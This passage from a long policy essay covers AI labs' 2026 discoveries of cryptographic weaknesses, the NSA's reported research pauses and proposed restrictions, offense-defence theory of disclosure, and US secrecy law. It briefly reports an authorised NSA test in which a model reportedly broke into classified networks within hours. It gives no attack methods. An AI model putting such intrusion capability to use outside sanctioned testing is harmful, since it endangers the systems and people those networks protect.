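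The results of tests run by others are harder to learn. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner publicly repeated what General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency (NSA), had told him privately about a test of Mythos on the government's own networks. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's secret communications. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, Rudd had said that the model broke into almost all of the classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". Warner was arguing for faster testing of new models before release. Social media users turned the remark into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach, although the event was an authorised drill and the agency had issued no statement.

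That account is third-hand, and nobody has published the test conditions, which the public would need to judge this alarming result. For example, a model that starts with some access to a network has a much easier task than one that starts outside.

By then the group of users had also grown. IBTimes UK reported in June that about 200 firms had kept access through Project Glasswing. A larger group can repair more software, but Anthropic also has to trust more people.

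### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the record of its models' pretraining loss in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Companies usually keep this kind of information private. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

Researchers calculate the loss by averaging −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Perfect prediction gives a loss of zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model gave every correct piece a probability of one half, its loss would be about 0.69 and its perplexity 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely continuations.

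METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated from OpenAI's data that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The usual scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power, would suggest a slowdown. OpenAI wrote that AI might conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

A curve of this sort is like the total energy of a fusion shot. A competitor can see from it how much progress the laboratory has made, and that faster progress is possible, but cannot work out from the curve alone which changes caused that progress. Regulators and forecasters can use the curve too, as METR did. OpenAI therefore gave the public a good deal of information about the pace of research while revealing fairly little about its trade secrets.

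Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement, because the unseen text was OpenAI's own code and a model's loss depends on the text as well as on the model. On 4 December Anthropic published its own figures on this measure. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and that developers could easily game it. If companies test on different texts, readers can compare a company's results with its own earlier ones, but not easily with those of other companies.

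### The cryptography findings

The best-known results that AI developers have withheld are mathematical. Much of the cryptography on the internet depends on problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard to solve. Powerful enough quantum computers could solve some of them, so governments were planning to move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics, well before the events of 2026. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the civilian standards. President Donald Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 to speed up the move, and the deadline for federal agencies was brought forward from 2035 to 2030.

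Sometime in the months before December, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, separately discovered that some of the cryptography used online was weaker than people had believed. Both companies say they promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government, but they have not given the dates.

On 30 November Anthropic published papers on the lattice mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum cryptography standards. Anthropic said that its method did not break either standard in practice, but that the company had become "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. Outside cryptographers judged the papers interesting but no threat to cryptography in use, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, a chronology by an independent cybersecurity expert (Soghoian, 2026). Also on 30 November, the technology news outlet The Information reported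 that OpenAI had recently paused work on potential breakthroughs in cryptography.

On 2 December the NSA advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which handle the government's classified information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. One reason it gave was that AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. It called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat", and added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later. It did not name the companies or the affected systems.

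In a calmer joint statement the same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. Both texts use the term "super intelligence" for advanced AI. Eight companies then backed the call for a faster transition. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

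The two messages are compatible, since a weakness may be serious over ten years and useless to a thief next week. But the government had disclosed that a problem existed and said very little about its size, so readers guessed at the rest. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the warning to Anthropic's lattice papers, the only relevant public research. The inference was natural, but Anthropic and OpenAI said three days later that the withheld weaknesses had nothing to do with those papers.

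The confusion mattered because someone who believed the warning was about lattice cryptography might have delayed moving to the new standards, which the government wanted everyone to adopt quickly. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian thinks this referred only to the published papers, and he criticises NIST for not clearly addressing the private disclosures.

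Also on 3 December, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' view that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. This was consistent with what the companies later confirmed, because they had described weaknesses but had not said that anyone could now read other people's messages.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, was the first named official to vouch for the discovery. After the NSA briefed the centre, he told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and "valid" and that it posed no immediate threat. Constantin (2026) relays the interview in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* and adds that the British agency placed the discovery in algorithms other than those in Anthropic's papers. Whitehouse's statement carries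 some weight because his government has its own codebreakers, but he learned of the discovery from the NSA, and it is unclear how far his agency had checked it.

### What the companies said on 5 December

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and that these discoveries led to the government's warning. The companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They added that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate danger.

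The companies also said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they would not publish their methods or the exact timelines of discovery. They were adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both were moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, with critical systems finishing sooner.

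The joint statement disclosed much more than the government had, but it left out most of what a cryptographer would want. Readers know who found the weaknesses and roughly how large they are. The size is enough to justify early replacement but not immediate alarm. Readers do not know the method or which algorithms are affected, and they have no access to the models. The companies also did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, so it is unclear whether this was independent rediscovery, in which another group reaches a withheld result by its own work. If two laboratories found the same flaw within months of each other, that would suggest that a third could soon find it too, while different flaws would suggest that there were more to find.

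Withholding the timelines is less clearly necessary than withholding the method. Dates do not help anyone attack a cipher, though a rival might use them to estimate how capable the models were at the time. Without dates, the public cannot check how quickly the companies reported the weaknesses or how long the government waited before warning anyone.

The announcement was also crisis management. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the government and the companies coordinated their statements to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the warning of 2 December, and Google and the software organisation Mozilla brought forward their moves to stronger encryption. Those who issued the statement had a strong reason to reassure people, though the timing does not make it less accurate.

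Some people outside the two companies and the US government also know the details. Soghoian reports that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, said the government or the companies had briefed his firm and that the matter was serious. Soghoian also understands that those who know the details have sworn to keep them secret and would risk losing their access if they spoke. He does not say how he learned this. Other specialists have published guesses about which algorithms are affected, but no official statement has confirmed any.

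### The pauses and the NSA's proposals

Unlike nearly everything in the account so far, the next part relies mostly on anonymous sources. On 6 December Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request. Google's work had largely stopped in November, and one of the sources said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries the Reuters story in full.

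The sources also described rules that the NSA was considering and had shared with the companies. People in the AI industry would need a US government security clearance for sensitive work on cryptography. The companies would have to limit their commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, and the NSA would get a first look at any significant finding in AI-backed codebreaking.

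Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, who would impose or enforce them, or how widely they would apply. It noted that the government often requires clearances for private employees who do sensitive work for it, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. The proposed first look resembles the prepublication review of papers at the weapons laboratories, but the government owned those laboratories, so the comparison doesn't show whether it has the legal power to demand the same of private companies.

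One of the sources said that classification could stop some non-American cryptographers from reading their own work. The companies employ specialists from many countries and would have to seek exemptions or confine the work to American staff. KMS Fusion seems to have had to limit its work to American citizens in a similar way.

The sources said AI researchers and cryptographers were frustrated with the pause. One said that it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only about 90 days behind American ones. Those figures come from someone who may want the pause to end. Soghoian, speaking on the record, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

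The Information had reported on 30 November that OpenAI had paused, and The New York Times reported on 3 December that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the NSA's behest. Reuters added the pause at Google and the proposed rules. Agreement between three news organisations makes the pauses more likely to be real, though they may share some sources.

Google and Anthropic did not respond to Reuters. OpenAI referred Reuters to the joint statement, which mentions no pause and defends testing models on cryptography as a way to give defenders time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to confirming the government's role, though he did not say that the NSA had asked his company to stop. On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" and said that the government had rightly decided that it gets to determine how such work proceeds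 and "who sees what when".

Some later accounts went further than the evidence. In a 7 December update to his chronology, Soghoian wrote that the NSA had already imposed a shutdown of the companies' research. Reuters had reported a pause at the agency's request and rules under consideration. The practical difference could be small, because a company that depends on the government for contracts or goodwill may find a request hard to refuse. But a request formally leaves the decision with the company, while an order would need some legal basis.

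The NSA, which had not answered Reuters, replied on 8 December. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency disputed claims that it had asked AI companies to stop studying the encryption used for online banking and private messages. Its reply conflicts with the anonymous accounts, but less directly if the agency meant only that it is not slowing AI, since officials could ask three companies to stop one narrow line of research and still believe that they were not holding back AI as a whole.

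## When withholding a result protects anyone

Fusion officials and AI companies have withheld results to make people safer, but withholding a result can also make people less safe, because defenders may need the same paper as attackers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then researchers at the University of Oxford, worked out what decides which group gains more. They wrote it soon after the argument over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages.

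Shevlane and Dafoe thought that people on both sides of the argument over GPT-2's release had borrowed ideas from computer security without checking whether they fitted AI. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped to copy the model, told them in an interview that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw, while OpenAI waited several months. The team behind Grover, a University of Washington model built to write fake news, argued that studying an attack helps people prepare for it. Both arguments make sense for software flaws, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that they carried over to AI.

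### Who gains from a publication

An attacker gains nothing from a paper if he would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it himself or learning it from other attackers. He also gains nothing if he cannot use it. To use it, he has to notice the paper and understand it, and he may need money, equipment or knowledge that it does not supply. Some defensive research helps attackers too, since anyone who knows how a detector works can try to design around it.

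The people who gain most are therefore those who can apply the result but could not have discovered it, a middle range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". This range depends on what the researcher releases. An insight that only a handful of scientists could have had helps even very capable groups, while ready-made code for exploiting a software flaw helps people with almost no skill. A model's weights mostly help those who could not afford to train it.

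It also matters whether defenders already knew the result and whether they can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe then ask how many more people will work on a solution after publication, whether an effective solution exists or the weakness is built into the system, and how hard it is to get the solution to everyone who needs it. A company can fix its own website in one place, but a flaw in a type of lock requires every building owner who uses it to act.

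They reject the common excuse for publishing that another group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field", since otherwise every group can use the others as its excuse. This works among people who could agree on a rule. It would have helped less in inertial confinement fusion (ICF), because American officials could impose a rule on Livermore but not on the physicists in Japan.

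Shevlane and Dafoe chose to count only effects on security, and only those from deliberate misuse. A paper could make people slightly less safe and still be worth publishing for its scientific benefits. Such benefits were a large part of the case for openness in ICF, which may one day supply energy.

Their factors suggest that secrecy is useful when rivals will not soon find the result themselves, using it takes something scarce, defenders do not need it, and the people who have it can keep it secret.

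### Rediscovery

Outsiders took years to rediscover some ICF results, such as the idea of laser fusion and the design of capsules. Other countries found it much harder to repeat the underground nuclear explosions or rebuild computer codes checked against nuclear tests.

The interval between independent discoveries seems to be much shorter in AI. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography within a few months of each other. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that both companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. Whether or not Anthropic and OpenAI found the same weakness, a third group with similar models could probably find one soon.

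Competing companies train similar models in similar ways, and each can set many copies to work on one problem. The number of groups looking also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each group has a 5% chance of finding a given weakness in any month. One group has about a 26% chance of finding it within six months. With ten groups, the chance that at least one finds it in that time is about 95%. This calculation treats the groups as independent, which real groups are not, but it shows why watching only the nearest rival is not enough.

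The same arithmetic is an argument for a coordinated pause. If only three or four companies have models good enough for this work and all of them stop, rediscovery becomes much less likely for a while, though it is hard to know who else is looking for the same result.

### Scarce resources

Secrecy matters least when the knowledge is useless without a machine that costs billions, because most readers can do nothing with it. But the scarcity of such machines also makes secrecy work better, because there are fewer rivals to keep the secret from, they take longer to repeat the work, and a leak does less damage. Inertial confinement fusion (ICF) had this advantage. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) cost about $3.5 billion, and a country that obtained its results would still need a comparable laser to build on them experimentally.

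AI needs a great deal of computing, but the cost of the computing needed for a given result is falling quickly. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. At the average rate, a task that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. If the cost of lasers had fallen at that rate, a second NIF would have cost about $20 million two years after the first.

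Epoch AI's figures describe tasks that models can already do, and a new mathematical result may need an unreleased model and a lot of expensive trial and error. But how well secrecy works depends on what it costs to reproduce the result, and a second group can use a later, cheaper model and knows there is something to find.

VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing. He does not say how much they would need. If he is right, the need for computing makes the weaknesses hard to exploit for now, which would fit the government's statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". A wealthy state might be able to exploit such a weakness years before ordinary criminals could. But the need for computing is a weaker barrier than the price of a laser, and much harder to monitor, because a code-breaking program can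 run in an ordinary data centre.

### Defence

The case for disclosure is strongest for software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also quite likely to find such flaws on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think it is usually right to publish a flaw once the software's maker has had time to fix it.

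The timetable broke down for PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that security researchers had audited PHP with OpenAI and Google models and found two critical flaws, which they reported. Word leaked early, and on 21 October PHP's developers shipped emergency fixes. Many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than website owners could update. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation.

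This was coordinated disclosure, and it seems to have worked reasonably well even though the secret got out. A software flaw only has to stay secret until a patch is available, and by the time this one became public, the developers had a patch that website owners could install. The secret could not have lasted much longer anyway, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new and see what the developers changed.

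There is no equivalent of a software patch against nuclear weapons. Shevlane and Dafoe imagine researchers publishing work on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. This would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities without making either country safer, because a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe concede that a country with its own bomb might deter an attack. But enrichment research mainly helps attackers, as do the parts of inertial confinement fusion research closest to weapons.

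A weakness in the mathematics of encryption falls between software and weapons, and the closest comparison in their paper is with door locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and wrote that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of replacing the system. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Encryption is easier to replace than locks, and the replacement is ready. NIST published the first post-quantum standards in 2024, according to *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI say that the mathematics behind these standards does not share the weaknesses they found.

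Defenders therefore need to know what to replace and how soon, but not how the attack works, so keeping the method secret harms them less than keeping the affected algorithms secret. A hospital with a small technical staff and hundreds of systems cannot fix the most exposed ones first if nobody will say which they are. Soghoian complains that NIST told organisations to hurry without naming any algorithms. He fears a rush like the one to fix computers before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. A hurried upgrade can itself take important systems down.

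In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to defend against than software flaws, because much of it exploits social habits. Criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. Detectors help only partly, since when Grover's developers used one to filter the model's fake articles, the ones that got through were harder to catch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make people less safe in "a significant fraction of cases", but they were thinking mostly of fake text and speech. The results that companies have worried about most in 2026 are software flaws and mathematical weaknesses. AI models found them, but the questions they raise are older. It makes more sense to judge each result by its own field than to ask whether publishing AI research is safe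 in general.

### Keeping the secret

The government owned the weapons laboratories, and their staff could lose their security clearances. That kept most ICF secrets for a long time, although newspapers reported in 1988 that the underground experiments had succeeded.

The cryptographic findings also stayed secret for months, according to VandeHei, who writes that the companies and the government had been talking privately since the summer. But the companies guard the findings themselves, and VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. A mathematical idea may fit into a few pages, which makes it easier to steal than most of what a weapons laboratory protects. A company also has to prevent its own models from repeating the discovery for a customer.

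Warning the public reveals part of the secret, because officials have to tell people which systems to replace, and this shows attackers where to look. Soghoian describes a cryptographer who tried to work out the affected algorithm from those the NSA had flagged in its guidance. Fusion officials had a similar problem when they ordered Keith Brueckner and KMS Fusion to stop work.

### Ninety days against seven months

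Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. One of the anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters about the pauses in research mentioned estimates that Chinese models were about 90 days behind American ones. Comparing these figures gives a rough idea of whether secrecy can last until the companies finish.

The companies have not published the dates of their discoveries, so the calculation needs an assumed starting date. The day they confirmed the weaknesses, 5 December 2026, is certainly too late. A reasonable alternative is 1 October, because Anthropic had reportedly put this research on hold that month. The 90-day figure is also uncertain. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The table assumes that a rival finds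 the same weakness after a delay exactly equal to its models' lag behind American ones, and compares the date of that discovery with 30 June 2027, when the companies' schedule ends.

| Assumed date of the American discovery | Rival 90 days behind | Rival nine months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | 30 December 2026, six months before the move is complete | 1 July 2027, one day after |
| 5 December 2026 | 5 March 2027, almost four months before | 5 September 2027, about two months after |

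If the lag is 90 days, the rival catches up well before the companies finish moving their systems. Secrecy still helps, because they plan to move their critical systems first, and every system they move before the rival catches up is safer. If the lag is nine months, they have just about enough time to move everything.

But this covers only two companies, which know the details and have unusually good engineers. American federal agencies have until 2030, and Parekh says some government deadlines are as late as 2035. A lag of 90 days or nine months makes little difference to an organisation that will need four years. For most of the internet, the public warning probably matters more than the secrecy because it gives people a reason to start.

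Secrecy cannot permanently protect encrypted data that somebody has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later, a practice that AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* calls "harvest now, decrypt later". Moving to new encryption protects later messages, but the adversary keeps the old ones. Delaying decryption helps if the data will soon be out of date, like a password that the owner is about to change. It does much less for medical records or the name of an informant.

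The calculation also assumes that a general lag predicts when a rival will make one particular discovery. This is doubtful because a lag of 90 days is an average over many tasks, while one discovery depends on whether anyone is looking, how good their mathematicians are, and luck. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a report of 30 November in which researchers in Finland and China credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies designed to withstand future computers. The report shows that a country can trail in general and still do well at finding flaws in cryptography, though it does not prove that Chinese models could find the withheld weaknesses, which may be quite different.

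The lag also doesn't matter if a spy copies the result, or if a foreign intelligence agency found the weakness years ago without AI. But comparing released models may understate how far ahead the American companies are, because they used unreleased ones.

The time a competent group needs to find this particular weakness, once it knows that one exists, would be a better basis for a decision than an average lag. The 1992 working group on nuclear secrecy recommended a similar measure. AI companies could test this directly by giving weaker models the same problem, with and without hints, and recording which ones solve it and at what cost. The results would themselves be sensitive.

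### The dispute over the NSA's proposals

Few of the people involved object to withholding the method. They disagree about whether the research should slow down and who should decide. The dispute is about the pause in research and the NSA's reported proposals for clearances, limits on commercial users and a first look at findings. Barrett reported that the agency disputed having asked for a pause.

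The fear of theft is the best argument for a pause, because nobody can steal an undiscovered result. VandeHei adds that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the most capable models and deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. Officials also had a practical reason to act, since the companies had told them that breaking encryption might only require enough computing power. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said that cooperation between the companies and the government was "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security". VandeHei considers the government's response sensible, although he compares the NSA's wider and largely hidden influence over unreleased models to a "secret regulatory regime".

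Sam Altman accepts the government's role on narrower grounds. In a Reuters story published by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, he calls encryption something of a special case because the government has "such a strong interest here". He was not conceding that officials should control AI research in general. His position is not obviously self-serving, since the rules would restrict OpenAI's own research. But OpenAI has reasons to stay on good terms with the government, and a large company can cope with clearance rules more easily than a small one.

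Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, agrees with much of this. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she welcomes closer coordination between companies, security agencies and researchers, and thinks people may need time to fix a system before anyone reveals how to break it. But she distinguishes careful disclosure from slowing discovery. People trust an encryption system because many capable researchers have tried to break it and failed, so stopping the attempts removes the reason for that trust. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her with approval in their joint statement, which suggests they were not enthusiastic about slowing down.

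Her argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a pause will prevent rediscovery, but a weaker one to the fear of theft, because a foreign group could copy in a day something it might take years to find. Whether the companies should continue then depends on whether they can protect their work well enough, and outsiders have little information about that.

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026) that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. He emphasises the government's record, including the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption device for which government agencies would have held the keys. Matt Blaze, who later published the master-key flaw, found a serious vulnerability in the chip, and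 the Clinton administration eventually abandoned it. Castro's other example is a NIST standard for generating cryptographic keys that the NSA had secretly influenced. NIST withdrew it after documents leaked by Edward Snowden exposed the NSA's efforts in 2013.

In both cases the government was trying to gain access to encrypted messages, which is different from delaying the publication of an attack. But the cases are relevant to whether the NSA should get a first look at new weaknesses. The agency protects the government's communications and also breaks other people's, so a weakness that nobody else knows about is valuable to it. Castro does not need to show that the NSA would misuse a first look, because the public could not tell if it did.

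Soghoian goes further than either of them, saying that telling the companies to stop cryptographic research is unwise and won't work anyway. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, with NIST rather than the NSA as its representative. Because the companies say the weaknesses have always existed, he also asks whether the NSA already knew about them. Only people with access to classified information can answer, and he offers no evidence that it did. If it did know, a pause would protect the agency's own methods as well as the public.

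In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026), Soghoian said experts had long expected an upgrade, but that it "shouldn't have happened in this rushed manner". The programme described the NSA's plan as a directive that would cut academic researchers off from AI tools for studying encryption. Reuters reported something weaker, a proposal to limit commercial users. But a professor who relies on a commercial model is a commercial user, and a company cannot easily distinguish her questions from an attacker's. Anthropic and OpenAI are already adding safeguards of this kind, so outside researchers may lose some access whatever the NSA decides.

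*AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry and independent experts have mostly sided with the critics. The critics' case is stronger against some proposals than others. Giving the NSA a first look would do defenders little harm if it had to warn them by a fixed date, but without a deadline it could leave them exposed for longer. Clearances would make theft harder, but fewer people would work on solutions, and Shevlane and Dafoe count that extra help as a benefit of disclosure. Limits on commercial users would hinder both unskilled attackers and honest outside researchers, but not a foreign state with its own models.

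A pause in research is the hardest measure to justify for long. For a few months it may reduce the risk of theft while the most important systems move to new encryption. After that, the companies would lose the chance to find the next weakness before somebody else does, and they would not know whether anyone abroad had stopped looking.

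## What the law allows a government to keep secret

It is unclear which law the government could have used to make the AI companies pause cryptographic research if they had refused the NSA's reported request. Ordinary classification rules do not cover private work, and the companies found the weaknesses with their own models. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials order an inventor who applies for a patent to keep a private invention secret, but a company that does not mean to publish has little reason to apply. The strongest statute is the Atomic Energy Act. According to Quist's chapter *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor are the only American statutes that set up a programme to restrict the spread of information.

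### Can a model hold Restricted Data?

Zhang and Henderson, of Princeton University, argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Atomic Energy Act could apply to AI models. They start from the Progressive case, in which the government argued that a writer had produced a secret by combining public facts. A language model trained on public text also combines public facts. If it told a user how to build a nuclear weapon, its developer might be communicating Restricted Data, even if the training data contained no secret documents. Officials could subpoena the developer, and the Attorney General could ask a court to block a release.

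The argument differs for open and closed weights. A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines can filter what users receive, so perhaps only a particular answer would be Restricted Data. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the filters and retrieve the information. Zhang and Henderson therefore think that open weights, or the part of them responsible for the nuclear information, might be secret as soon as training put the information there. If they are right, the developer would hold Restricted Data on ordinary computers, among staff without clearances, before releasing the weights.

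It is unclear what it means for a model's weights to contain a secret. A physicist who has read the open literature may be able to work out something classified, but nobody treats the physicist's memory as a classified document. Weights are more like a document in that people can copy them. But researchers cannot reliably identify which weights hold a given fact, so a rule that covered only those weights would be difficult to apply.

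The Act also requires the government to show that the defendant intended to injure the United States or had reason to expect injury. The judge in the Progressive case largely assumed this once he decided that the article was dangerous. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a developer's own warnings could serve as proof, and quote Anthropic's statement in October 2024 that its models were "substantially closer" to real nuclear, biological and chemical risks. This would be a bad result, because a company that tested its model and published the findings would be easier to prosecute than one that did no testing.

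No court has ruled on any of this. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds, because private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies but not for smaller ones. They also doubt that restricting information is the right approach once an ordinary person can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets.

Even on the broadest reading, the Act covers only nuclear information. It might cover a secret fuel capsule design for inertial confinement fusion (ICF) that a model worked out, but not a web browser flaw, a better training method or a weakness in a cipher. It therefore does not cover the cryptographic findings of 2026.

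### A born secret rule for AI

Some writers want a law that would go further. War on the Rocks (2025) published an argument for treating high-risk models as strategic national assets, whose author had written at length about the harms of government secrecy but thought transparency could not deal with the possibility that China would build very advanced AI first. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examined how such a law might work. Congress would let an agency classify AI research, including research done outside government, much as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear data. They did not recommend the policy above others and acknowledged that enforcing it would be much harder than in nuclear physics, because AI research needs no material as scarce as plutonium.

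The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, is the main obstacle to a law requiring research to be kept secret. Opponents can argue that research is speech, and that the government can almost never justify a rule that stops speech before anyone hears it.

The first premise is strong for papers and weaker for models. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic research, and probably commercial research too, although perhaps less fully. They think training algorithms are probably protected, because engineers write, read and argue about them. They do not extend this view to weights, because weights instruct a machine and nobody reads them as an argument. They draw a comparison with a skyscraper, whose design is partly expressive and partly functional. Critics would answer that the comparison fails for language models, because producing language is their function. The Supreme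 Court has never decided whether software is speech, or whether weights are.

A prior restraint is an order that forbids speech in advance, and courts presume that it is unconstitutional. Classifying a document does not by itself stop a publisher from printing it. When The New York Times obtained the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, the government had to ask the courts to stop publication, and in 1971 it lost. A licensing scheme is a milder restraint. Mark and Scher say courts may accept one if its standards are clear, decisions are quick, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. A law that required approval before a company released a model would therefore be easier to defend than a law that made papers secret.

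The third premise depends on the evidence. Under a test from the Pentagon Papers case, the government has to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The judge in the Progressive case thought an article on the hydrogen bomb met this test. In 2025 Mark and Scher doubted that publishing AI research would meet it, since no AI system had yet caused comparable destruction. The government would now have a better case for blocking publication of a working attack on encryption that banks still use. But its agencies played down the immediate danger in their joint statement of 2 December, and a publisher's lawyers would quote that.

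Some other restrictions are easier for the government to defend in court. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was near. Mark and Scher think the ruling would help a government trying to restrict the release of dangerous models. The analogy is imperfect because the law covered help given in coordination with the groups. It left people free to speak independently, which is closer to what a researcher does in publishing a paper. Courts have also upheld rules on software, including files for 3D-printed guns, because of what the software does. These precedents apply better to model weights than to a written explanation of how to break a cipher.

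Congress would also have to act. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), agencies have needed clear authority from Congress to settle questions of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher are sure AI licensing is such a question. They consider the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in his 2023 order on AI, a poor substitute because it exists to secure supplies, not to restrict them.

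Even with a new law, the ordinary process for writing regulations is slow. Two White House reviews can take 90 days each, with 30 to 60 days of public comment between them. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule. A rival 90 days behind could find a withheld result well before the rule took effect. The process has exceptions for military matters and emergencies, and Mark and Scher want Congress to add more.

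Clearances could avoid much of the constitutional problem. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced an agreement in which Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to submit his writing for prepublication review. Snepp had published a book without doing so, and the government took the profits. If the NSA required clearances for cryptographic work, as Reuters reported it was considering, researchers would agree to similar limits when they signed for a clearance. The dispute would then be about whether the agency could make a private company require its researchers to sign, since the government could hardly prosecute a mathematician simply for lacking a clearance.

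### Earlier attempts to control cryptography

The government has tried to restrain private cryptographers before. In the late 1970s academics began to publish serious work on encryption, a field the NSA had nearly monopolized until then. In 1978 officials imposed a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. They withdrew it after a public outcry.

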